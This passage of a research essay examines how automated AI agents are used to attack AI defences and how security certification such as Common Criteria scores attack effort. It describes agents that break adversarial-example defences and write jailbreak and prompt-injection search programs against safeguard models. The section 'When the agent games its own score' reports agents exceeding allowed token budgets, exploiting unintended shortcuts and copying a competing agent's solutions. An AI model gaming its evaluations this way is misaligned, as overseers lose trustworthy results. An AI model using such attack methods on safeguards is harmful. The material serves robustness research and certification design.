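The results were repeatable, with a standard deviation below 0.2 points over three independent runs on the same model. Another laboratory using the same code would probably get a similar figure, although the experiment did not test that.

### Agents that read the defence's code

An agent is a language model that can run code, look at the result and decide what to do next. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do an expert's whole job of attacking image defences. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return copies altered by no more than the permitted amount. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its accuracy without an attack.

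The team filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 that described distinct defences with public code. Most of that code did not run even after a few hours of manual work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 defences from a Google course on evaluating robustness. The course defences use ideas from the research literature but are written to be short and easy to analyse.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so the team built an agent that follows an expert's steps. It gets the defence running, makes it differentiable, tries a single step along the gradient, and finally runs a full attack with many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real-world code, the agent completed these four steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real-world defences respectively, a final success rate of 21%. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending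 on the model.

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an old programming library, because the models kept calling functions that the library did not contain. A certification scheme could remove this obstacle by requiring applicants to supply a working copy of the defence with a documented interface. The failures in the last step were more like those of a weak human attacker. When the gradient was misleading, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

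In the July 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the teaching defences (75%) but only 13% of the real-world ones. A laboratory that judged its agent by the teaching defences could therefore greatly overestimate its ability to break real-world ones.

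No later scores seem to have been published, but agents have improved so much since mid-2025 that current ones could probably score well above 37%. The agents tested also missed less than 63% of the breakable defences, because some defences count as unbroken however good the agent is. An example is an adversarially trained classifier whose accuracy falls from 87% to 47% under the best known attack.

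The team also published the agents' logs, including those of unsuccessful attempts, in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which lists them by defence and model. A reviewer can check, without paying for another run, whether an agent ran out of attacks to try or never got the software to run.

### Agents that write attack programs

*Claudini* (2026) gives agents a narrower task with more room for invention. The agent writes programs that search for attacks on a language model, and the program with the best score wins. All the programs have the same aim, which is to find a short sequence of tokens $x$ that makes the model produce a chosen output $t_1,\dots,t_T$ when someone adds it to a prompt $c$. They try to minimise

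$$L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\big(t_i\mid c,x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

The loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain to produce the chosen output. GCG, the white-box attack that adds tokens to a request, uses this loss, and so do most of its more than 30 successors.

The researchers gave the agent 33 of these existing programs with their scores. In each round, the agent read the results so far, wrote a new program, submitted it for testing and studied the outcome. It could build on its own earlier programs as well as the original 33. Every program got the same computing budget, counted in arithmetic operations. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

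The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. During development, the agent tested its programs on a single harmful request with a small compute budget. The researchers then ran the programs on 40 requests the agent had not seen, with 300 times as much compute per attack. The best existing program succeeded on 47.5% of them. In two independent runs of 100 rounds each, the agent's best programs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

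The researchers picked the best program from each run by its success on the 40 test requests, so these two figures are slightly too high. The existing programs' 47.5% is inflated in the same way, since it was the best of 33, and the gap is too large for selection alone to explain. A certifier who wanted an exact rate would need to test the chosen program on new requests.

In the second experiment, the agent developed programs on three small, undefended models without ever seeing the defence, trying to make the models produce random tokens. The researchers then used the programs for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a defence that Nasr and colleagues had also broken with an automated search. The best program succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best of 25 existing programs reached 82% after an automatic tuning tool had made 100 attempts to improve each one.

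The second result is impressive but not adaptive in Athalye and colleagues' sense, because the agent used no knowledge of the defence. The agent produced a better general attack, which a laboratory could add to a fixed suite. The first result is closer to tailoring, since the agent worked directly against the safeguard, but the researchers had fixed the loss and chosen the output that the attack should force. Tramèr and colleagues regarded the choice of loss as the key to a good adaptive attack, so people had done an important part of the expert's work.

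The agent also depended heavily on earlier research. With all 33 programs, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on the random-token task. When it started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 without it. Most of the progress came from combining existing methods and tuning their settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect this was partly due to their set-up, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea, while a person can test a partly formed idea and see what happens.

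*Claudini* proposes that such a search should be the minimum bar for evaluating a defence, and that robustness claims are not credible if the defence cannot survive one. This seems right, because developers can reasonably be expected to run a search themselves when it takes little human effort and beats the published attacks. But the proposal doesn't specify a budget for the search or the success rate at which a defence fails, and a requirement would need both. The search also needs the model's gradients, so the developer has to share the weights or run it in-house.

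Other researchers use the same loop without gradients. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent revises a single program that generates jailbreaks. A fixed evaluation script runs the program against the target models, has three judges score the replies, and determines whether to keep the change. The script limits each run by clock time, which suits research on one machine. But two laboratories with different hardware would do different amounts of searching in the same time, so a budget in operations or queries is better for certification.

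### When the agent games its own score

In the first run against the safeguard, the agent stopped finding real improvements after about 95 rounds and began to exploit the scoring. It used more tokens than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and began each search from the previous best result. Its score on the development request improved a lot, but its success on the unseen requests did not. On the random-token task, GPT-5.5 found a valid but unintended shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers told it not to use it. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed a competing agent on the same computers and copied from its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

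Unseen test requests protected the results in the first case, but in the others people had to notice what was happening and step in. A laboratory using such a search for certification would have to enforce the limits in the test software, keep each run isolated, and record every intervention. Otherwise an operator could change the verdict by stopping or restarting a run, and the report would not show it.

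### How much depends on the attacking model

Tests of language models often use a second language model to write the attacks directly. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured what this adds in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a paper that contains a forged review score. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers all its attempts and the replies, while the defending model starts each round in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models five times per scenario, for 945 contests in total.

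| Defending model | Broken in round 1 | Broken by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising in the last round, so these figures also depend on the number of rounds allowed. Repetition alone does not explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones succeeded in none.

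Attack success also depended on the defender's memory, falling from 57.4% with fresh sessions to 31.5% when the defending model had access to the earlier rounds. A test report therefore has to state what each side can access from earlier rounds. Fresh sessions are the more cautious choice if a real attacker can open a new chat.

Different attackers also found different successful inputs. The best single attacker found 15 distinct ones against Opus 4.6, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini. All three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53, but they used three times as many contests, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

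Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the attacking model more directly in *CART*. Their system has a challenger that writes the tests, a target that answers and a judge that scores the answers. After each round, the system draws a random number for each category of risk from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(f+1,\,n-f+1)$, where $f$ is the number of failures in $n$ tests, and it usually tests the category with the highest number next. The number averages 0.75 for a category with eight failures in ten tests and 0.5 for an untested one, so the system concentrates on known weaknesses but still tests the other categories.

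The team kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and tried seven models as challenger and seven as judge, giving 49 pairings. The target's measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. The choice of challenger explained 73.9% of the variation and the choice of judge 5.6%. Much of the challenger effect came from GPT-5.5. The failure rate averaged 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as challenger and between 12.7% and 25.8% with each of the other six.

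The small figure for judges is an average and could mislead a certifier. With GPT-5.5 as challenger, the failure rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge. Part of that range may be chance, since the experiment had one run per pairing, and part comes from the judge's scores steering the later rounds of the search.

Zhang and colleagues caution that their failure rates do not estimate how often a model fails in use. The system is designed to return to weaknesses it has found, so it can produce a high rate by trying many versions of one successful attack. Zorz (2026) warns of the same problem in commercial testing in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, where many findings may be one attack repeated. CART requires each new test to differ from earlier ones in some respect, such as its language or setting, and records what changed. This makes it easier for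 a reviewer to count distinct weaknesses.

A low failure rate can also come from a weak attacker. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the attacking model refused to write an attack in 3 of the 10 rounds against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made Gemini look more robust than it was. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, reports trying an automated adaptive attack called AutoDojo. It barely improved on the original fixed attacks in the setting tested, and the researchers left it out of their adaptive results. A certifier should want the same honesty from an applicant, because running a tool labelled adaptive is poor evidence of thorough testing unless the tool did better than the fixed attacks somewhere, ideally on a version of the product without the defence.

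### What a scheme can freeze

To make an automated search repeatable, a certification scheme has to decide which parts stay the same from one test to the next.

| What stays fixed | What another laboratory can repeat | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The finished attack | The same inputs or program on any system | Whether the attack suits a new defence |
| The search procedure and budget | The same amount and kind of searching | The attack it finds, and how good the agent is |
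| The agent's model version as well | The search with an equally capable agent | The attack it finds, because of chance |

Replaying a finished attack unchanged is the most repeatable option and the least adaptive. Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed each sequence three times against each model. The attacks succeeded again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had first broken, but in only 11.8% on the other two. A library of such attacks would therefore be a poor test of the next applicant's model.

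The 67.2% success rate also makes stored failures harder to use as proof. About a third of the replay trials failed even on the original target, because a language model's replies vary, like a randomised classifier's answers, and because the replay used a stricter definition of success. Here too, the scheme needs a rule for when a replayed attack counts as successful.

Hosted models add another difficulty because the provider can change them. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an automated attacker that needed at most 50 queries to find a text that always got past the strongest single prompt defence tested on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack no longer worked in later tests, and the researchers could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or their own test conditions were responsible. A certifier who needs to defend a failing verdict should have the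 developer preserve the exact version tested.

If a scheme fixes the search procedure and budget, the attack can still adapt to the system being tested. The best available example is the pair of *Claudini* runs against the safeguard, which produced very different algorithms. One combined two earlier methods, while the other built on a third and added a step to help the search escape when it gets stuck. Yet they had similar success, on 30 and 32 of the 40 requests. A scheme would do better to require that runs agree on the verdict than on the attack. If the pass mark were an attack success rate of at most 20%, for example, the safeguard would have failed in both runs.

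Two runs are still few. With 40 requests, sampling error alone is about 13 percentage points either way, and a third run might have got stuck early. If one search in five misses a weakness, a single clean run is weak evidence of robustness, but three independent runs would all miss the weakness less than 1% of the time. The procedure should therefore include repeated runs and count the worst result.

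The agent's model version also needs to be held constant, because the same procedure gives very different results with different agents. On the random-token task, programs written by GLM-5.1 did worse than automatically tuned versions of existing programs, while those written by Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 did far better. The software around the model matters too. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran with a single underlying model, success rates differed by 23.3 points between the attackers' software set-ups.

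Repeatable tests require freezing the methods available to the agent as well as the agent itself. In the run that started with only GCG, Opus 4.6 found a published attack online and downloaded a small model to help carry it out. A year later, the same agent with the same instructions would find more attacks and models online. A laboratory that wants comparable results therefore has to cut off the agent's internet access and store a dated copy of the methods the agent may use.

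Even then, a repeated test can differ by chance. CART can hold its own random choices constant, but only if the history is the same, and one different reply from a model sends the search down another path. If the full record is stored, a reviewer can still follow what happened in a past test. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out that automated searches usually record which attacks worked but don't state the conditions that made them work. Anyone judging later whether an update has fixed the weakness needs to know those conditions.

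### When the agent is withdrawn or surpassed

Suppose a scheme requires a search with a named commercial model, and the provider withdraws that model a year later. Laboratories can still replay the stored attacks that made a system fail. If a system passed, another laboratory can read the logs to check that the agent used its budget sensibly, but it can't rerun the search.

Replacing the agent could change the result dramatically. In CART's experiment, Kimi K2.6 failed 12.7% of tests on average with Gemini 3.1 Pro as challenger and 57.8% with GPT-5.5. If the maximum failure rate for passing were 20%, that switch would turn a pass into a fail with no change to the product. Before replacing its agent, a scheme should run the old and new ones on the same several reference systems, which is possible only while both agents are available.

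A laboratory can keep a copy of an open-weight agent, which avoids the problem of withdrawal. Using one need not weaken the test. On the random-token task, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 reached a loss of 0.24 on unseen targets, slightly lower than the 0.26 reached by Opus 4.6. Its best program for attacking the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 92% of cases, compared with 84% for Opus 4.6's. But developers can also download the agent and tune their products to it, as they can with AutoAttack.

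An old certificate remains true when a better agent appears, because the product did withstand the earlier search, with that budget, on that date. But the certificate becomes less useful, because real attackers will use the better agent. The scheme can limit this loss by giving certificates an expiry date, or by requiring a new search when a new agent breaks reference defences that the old one could not.

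Defining the required agent by what it can do, instead of by name, would also help. A scheme could require an agent that breaks a stated share of a reference set of defences within the budget, and raise the share as agents improve. The reference set would have to include defences with unpublished weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues warn that the published attacks on the defences in their benchmark may be in models' training data. They did not think this had inflated their scores, because giving the agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped it. However, a more capable agent would make better use of such a paper.

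Automation makes frequent retesting affordable, and evidence suggests that language models need it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an attacking model found failures without a human expert in a campaign that took days. On matched attacks, robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of the gain disappeared in the minor update to Fable 5.1. A certificate for Fable 5 would have overstated the robustness of Fable 5.1, even if the certification scheme still used the best attacking agent available.

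## How security certification already rates attacks made by experts

Since the 1990s, security certifiers have required laboratories to invent attacks under Common Criteria, an international standard for IT products such as smart cards, operating systems and network equipment. Evaluators choose the attacks, but the standard sets out how to search for weaknesses and how to score the effort each successful attack needs. A product with a known weakness can still pass if exploiting it would take more effort than the certificate covers.

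The arrangement under which countries recognise each other's certificates had 36 participants in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. But for most products, recognition covers only the lower levels of evaluation, where the assumed attacker is weakest.

### From the design documents to an attack

Before the evaluation, the developer writes a Security Target, which lists the product's security functions, the assumptions about where people will use it and the level of assurance it should reach. This document largely serves as a threat model. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, explains in a guide for evaluators that a weakness counts only if it compromises one of the listed functions. For example, a product may still pass even if an attacker can make it stop responding, as long as those functions are not compromised. Attacks that the assumptions rule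 out do not count either. A developer can therefore make the evaluation easier by promising less. To prevent this, buyers can insist on a protection profile, which states the security needs for a whole type of product.

The evaluator starts with the design documents and notes anything that looks prone to error, such as an unusually complicated interface, then searches the public literature and lists possible weaknesses. The evaluator removes those that the assumptions rule out, plans an attack for each of the rest and estimates how much effort it would take. The evaluator does not need to test attacks that are clearly too hard for the assumed attacker, but tries the others and rescores any that succeed, using the effort they actually took. Tramèr and colleagues worked in much the same way when they broke thirteen defences.

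The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CCMB, 2022), the evaluators' manual published by the Common Criteria Maintenance Board, distinguishes tasks that need judgement from tasks that do not. Evaluators "check" something by making a simple comparison, which requires no expertise, and "examine" something by using expertise to analyse it. They have to "examine" the results of their attacks to decide whether the product is resistant. A certification scheme can thus make expert judgement part of its procedure without specifying the attack.

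Evaluators may also add tests that occur to them along the way, provided they record them. For each planned test, they have to document the suspected weakness, the equipment, the starting conditions, the steps, what to observe, the expected results and how to end the test, so that another evaluator can repeat it and get an equivalent result. The finished attack therefore has to be repeatable, even if the search that led to it is not.

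### What each level adds

The Common Criteria term for this work is vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). It has five levels and four grades of attacker: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High.

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Searches public sources |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Also searches the user guidance, design and security architecture |
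| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Also searches a selected part of the implementation, such as source code, focusing on areas of concern |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Analyses all the evidence, including the full implementation, by a method planned in advance |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | Does the same work as at level 4, against a stronger attacker |

Levels 1 and 2 assume the same attacker and differ only in how hard the evaluator looks. Level 2 is more demanding because the evaluator can find unpublished weaknesses.

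At levels 1 and 2, CCMB does not expect evaluators to know specific conference proceedings or detailed university theses, but from level 3 upwards their search should cover both. Attacks on machine-learning models often appear first in conference papers, so an evaluator could follow the rules at level 2 and still miss a published attack on the applicant's defence. The division may suit ordinary software, but a scheme for AI should probably require the wider search at every level.

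At level 3, evaluators may not know in advance which steps they will take, and they report those steps afterwards. At level 4, they must state beforehand what information they will consider, how they will examine it and what kinds of flaw they will look for, but they can still follow up unexpected findings. At level 5, they should agree the approach with the certification body. A laboratory could plan a tailored attack on an AI model in the same way, committing to study every component of the defence but not deciding in advance which attacks to use.

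Evaluators do not have to look for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit. If they find one anyway, they report it as a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) points out that evaluators tend to disregard attacks that clearly need an attacker two or more grades stronger. This saves work, but a low-level certificate therefore gives little information about what an expert could do.

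### Points for effort

An attack's score, its attack potential, is the sum of the points for five factors. These are the values in the 2022 methodology:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
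| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. "Proficient" people are familiar with how this type of product behaves, while experts also understand its underlying algorithms and can develop new attacks. Several experts count as "multiple" only if the attack needs expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

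The developer shares restricted knowledge with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack uses up and whether anyone would notice. If the attacker could never get enough access, the attack does not count.

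The total determines which levels the product can meet.

| Total for a successful attack | Attacker needed | Levels met | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | None |

The product fails if even one successful attack scores below the required score. When an attacker can trade one factor for another, for example by using better equipment to save time, the evaluator uses the combination with the lowest score.

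ISO/IEC published a newer edition of the methodology, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026. It keeps the five levels but changes the annex on vulnerability assessment from informative, as it was in the 2022 edition, to normative, meaning that the annex is now part of the requirements.

### Scoring an attack on an image classifier

Suppose a company sells an image classifier with a new defence, and an evaluator succeeds in breaking it. The evaluator is an expert (6 points) and took between two weeks and a month (4). The attack required design information that the company shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3). Anyone can buy a copy of the product and attack it at home, so access is unlimited (0), and the evaluator used an ordinary computer and a simple script (0). The total is

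$$4+6+3+0+0=13$$

This falls in the Enhanced-Basic band. The product meets levels 1 and 2 and fails levels 3, 4 and 5.

Now suppose someone publishes the attack as a script that anybody can run within a day. The attack scores 0 for time, 0 for expertise because a layman can run it, 0 for knowledge because the information is public, and 0 for both access and equipment. The total falls from 13 to 0, and the product fails all five levels even though it hasn't changed. The table shows these two cases and three variations.

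| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Levels met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's attack | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 and 2 |
| The same, with the attack program rated as specialised | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 1 to 3 |
| The same as the first, but using weights that only a few employees can see | 4 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 1 to 4 |
| An expert rebuilds the attack in a week from a published paper | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | None |
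| A layman runs a published script in a day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The second row depends on a fine distinction between standard and specialised equipment. CCMB counts "simple attack scripts" as standard but the development of "more extensive attack scripts or programs" as specialised. In an example from IPA, an expert needs up to two weeks to modify an attack tool from the internet and use it successfully. IPA rates the modified tool as specialised, which adds 4 points to bring the total to 12. Most tailored attacks on classifiers also modify existing code, so two careful evaluators could easily give the same attack different scores, 13 and 17.

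Computing power raises a similar question. The methodology gives hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as an example of specialised equipment. An attacker today can rent comparable power by the hour, so a laboratory could reasonably count it as standard equipment.

The third row shows how much credit the method gives for secrecy. Critical knowledge adds 11 points, more than three months of work does. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence, and give the defender no credit for hiding it. Common Criteria evaluators may use the confidential design to find the attack, but they add points for the information a real attacker would have to obtain. The resulting rating is a sensible estimate of effort at the time of the test, but if the weights leak, the 21-point attack drops to 10 points. A certifier of AI models should therefore report the knowledge points separately,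 so that a buyer can see how much of the rating depends on secrecy.

In the fourth row, publishing the idea alone is enough to make the product fail. Even a complicated attack can lose most of its points once a good description is available. An AI agent that found the attack unaided could have the same effect, because it would replace the expert and eliminate most of the time needed.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a successful attack. In Common Criteria, an attack succeeds if it defeats a function listed in the Security Target. If the Security Target promised correct classification under every permitted change, one misclassified altered image would be enough. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets more than a quarter of test images wrong under AutoAttack, and both the attack and the model are public. Even if running AutoAttack takes a proficient person, the attack scores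 only 3, so the model would fail every level.

The Security Target for a classifier therefore has to state a tolerable failure rate. It might specify at least 60% robust accuracy, and the evaluator would score the effort needed to push accuracy below that level.

### The European scheme

The European Commission established the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, by regulation in January 2024. Its certificates have two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, takes its definitions of these levels from the EU's Cybersecurity Act. "Substantial" concerns attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" concerns those with significant skills and resources.

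Under the EUCC regulation, AVA_VAN.1 and 2 correspond to "substantial" and AVA_VAN.3 to 5 to "high". The 13-point attack would therefore limit the classifier to a "substantial" certificate. If the laboratory judged the attack script to be specialised rather than simple, the total would rise to 17 and the classifier could receive a "high" certificate at AVA_VAN.3.

### How schemes keep evaluators consistent

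IPA contrasts Common Criteria with commercial security testing, where methods and quality vary between providers. The Common Criteria method is meant to lead evaluators at different accredited laboratories to the same results. It is also meant to stop evaluators from demanding more security than the buyer needs, which is a risk when there is no limit on how hard an expert can attack.

CCMB acknowledges that evaluators find some weaknesses because a document reminds them of a flaw in a similar product. This method is "not reproducible in approach", but the evaluator documents the weaknesses so that others can repeat the conclusions. For the focused search at level 3, CCMB likewise expects evaluators to reach the same conclusion about the product's assurance even if their steps vary. That seems optimistic for a new kind of defence, where one evaluator may see a weakness that another misses.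 It is more plausible for familiar products whose usual weaknesses every laboratory knows.

The certification body helps keep ratings consistent across laboratories. It can tell a laboratory about known weaknesses, list the generic ones for a type of product and impose a different way of scoring. It reviews the laboratory's work and confirms or rejects the verdict. Because it sees reports from several laboratories, it can notice when one scores similar attacks more generously than the others.

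Certification bodies also have to agree with each other. The Maintenance Board (CCMB) collects corrections and interpretations that apply to all of them in *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). The October 2025 version has 263 pages and marks each solution as mandatory, recommended or still open. Under the EUCC, certification bodies that issue "high" certificates must also undergo regular peer assessment.

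Experts have agreed on more detailed guidance for some technologies. European laboratories, certifiers and manufacturers of smart cards adapted the points table to attacks on chips, so an evaluator can look up the agreed rating for a particular kind of equipment instead of deciding alone what "specialised" means.

Common Criteria also offers a more standardised alternative to attack-based evaluation. In specification-based evaluation, the requirements for a type of product set out more of what the evaluator does (ISO/IEC, 2022). This makes results easier to compare but leaves the evaluator less room to invent attacks. The standard has had to accommodate both approaches, and a scheme for AI would similarly have to combine fixed attacks with tailored ones.

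### Fake faces and fingers

Biometric testing comes closest to what an AI scheme would need, because laboratories already build attacks against a component that is often a machine-learning model. A face or fingerprint reader usually includes a detector meant to distinguish a living person from an imitation. In a presentation attack, someone tries to fool the reader with a printed photograph, a mask or an artificial finger.

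ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing such detectors. Testers group the imitations into types, such as printed photographs or silicone masks, and calculate an error rate for each type. If they present type $s$ to the reader $N_s$ times, and $D_i$ equals 1 when the detector recognises presentation $i$ as an attack and 0 when it does not, the error rate is

$$E_s=1-\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}D_i$$

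For a given attack potential, testers report the highest error rate among the attack types that fall within it. Suppose the detector misses 2 of 100 photographs and 15 of 100 masks. If both types are within the attacker's reach, the result is 15%, not the average of 8.5%, because an attacker would choose the mask. Adding an ineffective type of attack cannot improve this figure, though it can improve the summary score in Talluri's software. Testers also report how often the detector rejects genuine users, because a detector that rejected everyone would never miss an attack.

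The standard defines the measurements and leaves the choice of imitations and the pass mark to others. For Common Criteria, an international community of biometrics specialists drafted shared "toolboxes" of presentation attacks, which let two laboratories at least start from the same kinds of attack. Common Criteria announced drafts for face, eye and vein recognition in July 2020 and for fingerprints that December.

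Laboratories may still get different results, because making a convincing mask takes skill. Digital attacks are easier to repeat, since one laboratory can send another an exact copy of an altered image, whereas the result of a mask attack also depends on how someone holds up the mask. But a toolbox for AI models would go out of date faster than one for biometric systems, because developers can invent a new defence for a classifier at any time, while the range of materials for a fake finger is fairly limited.

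### A points table for deep learning

Standards bodies are now adapting the scoring to AI. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal that the British Standards Institution put out for comment, calls for a points table for deep-learning image recognition. It argues that evaluators cannot apply the general table without modification or more guidance, and suggests using terms from the research literature, such as black-box access, GPU time, the number of queries and how visible the changes to the image are. The table would also help evaluators match the four grades of attacker to the three assurance levels in EU law.

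According to the proposal, about 2,750 papers published from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software weakness. Another 613 mentioned "poisoning attacks", which corrupt the training data. An evaluator with a few months for a low-level evaluation cannot study them all, but could use an adapted table to set aside attacks that need too much effort.

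BSI sketches how an evaluator would test AI in three cases. For low-risk personal uses, the evaluator would focus on black-box attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product. For an automated checkout, the evaluator would test physical attacks, such as a printed patch that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one. For autonomous driving, the evaluator would assume full knowledge of the model, its training data and its defence, and would look for attacks that have broken the same or similar defences. The evaluator would also make promising digital attacks work under real lighting and camera angles.

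The last case comes close to an adaptive attack, and its inclusion in a proposal for a standard is encouraging. But reserving full-knowledge attacks for high-risk products could be a mistake. Many companies build products on models whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker can have the weights whatever risk level the regulator assigns to the product. The existing methodology handles this better, because under it evaluators should assume that attackers have any public source code. Physical attacks are also the wrong focus for a service that accepts uploaded images.

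The standard is at an early stage. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026), from the working group responsible for Common Criteria at ISO, reported in March that the points table was a working draft. The group has also started ISO/IEC 26160, which would extend the Common Criteria standards to AI functions, and is studying whether those standards' concept of a product fits AI and cloud services at all.

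### How subjective the scores are

The best way to measure disagreement would be to have several laboratories score the same attack independently. Public results of this kind seem scarce, but the methodology gives reasons to expect disagreement. CCMB states that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It also lets evaluators choose intermediate values when a factor is close to a boundary. If the attack on the classifier took five weeks, an evaluator could reasonably give 5 points for time instead of 4 or 7. The total would rise from 13 to 14, and the product would meet level 3.

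The manual's worked example is hard to reproduce. In it, a system protects accounts with a code of at least four digits and limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Excluding repeated digits and simple sequences leaves 5,026 four-digit codes, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours.

CCMB gives this attack a total of 1 point, assuming a layman with easy access and standard equipment. But its own table gives 1 point for 42 hours and 1 for easy access, for a total of 2. "Easy" also means that the attacker needs access for less than a day, so 42 hours seems to require "moderate" access, which would bring the total to 5. All three totals are in the lowest band, so the verdict is the same. But they differ by up to four points, which is the width of the Enhanced-Basic band, and near a boundary that difference would decide whether the product passed.

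Defenders of the method can reply that it makes disagreements visible. Evaluators have to report the value of each factor for every weakness they find, so an applicant can challenge a specific judgement, such as the rating of a script, and the certification body can settle it for future cases. The applicant would have much less to challenge if the laboratory simply called an attack "difficult". This reply is convincing only for attacks that the evaluator has found. The score does not cover missed attacks, so a weak laboratory that finds nothing will pass the product without scoring anything.

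### Cost and delay

In 2019 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates. In a statement that Common Criteria published, the centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, that UK demand was limited, and that running a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources. New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in 2021.

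The UK still recognises certificates from elsewhere and helps write the requirements, so it did not reject the method outright. The arrangement grew from 31 participants in September 2019 to 36 in August 2025. But 18 countries issued certificates in both January 2019 and March 2023, and the new members announced in 2024 and 2025 all joined only to use certificates. Governments seem to find the results useful but expensive to produce. An AI scheme would probably also have to rely on a few countries, because few people can design strong attacks on AI.

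Changes to the standard also take time. The 2022 edition required communities to rewrite their protection profiles, and CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, reported "significant challenges" in doing so. Because of the delays, IPA continues to accept some applications under the previous version for six months after the new profile appears. Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2024) noted that the original EUCC regulation set no end date for the use of older versions. Developers of AI defences will not wait for this process, so a scheme should keep its list of known attacks in a document it can update without revising the standard.

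Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years. Five years may be reasonable for a chip that stays the same, but the classifier's score could fall from 13 to 0 on the day someone publishes a script. A scheme for AI models should rescore known attacks whenever a relevant tool or paper appears. The evaluator's report already lists the residual vulnerabilities and the points for each one, which is the information needed for rescoring.

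## Writing an adaptive-testing requirement for AI systems

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act deal with adversarial testing, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither mentions adaptive attacks, so whoever writes the detailed standards has to decide whether to require them. A poorly worded requirement could let systems pass with defences that merely confuse a known attack.

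### What the AI Act demands

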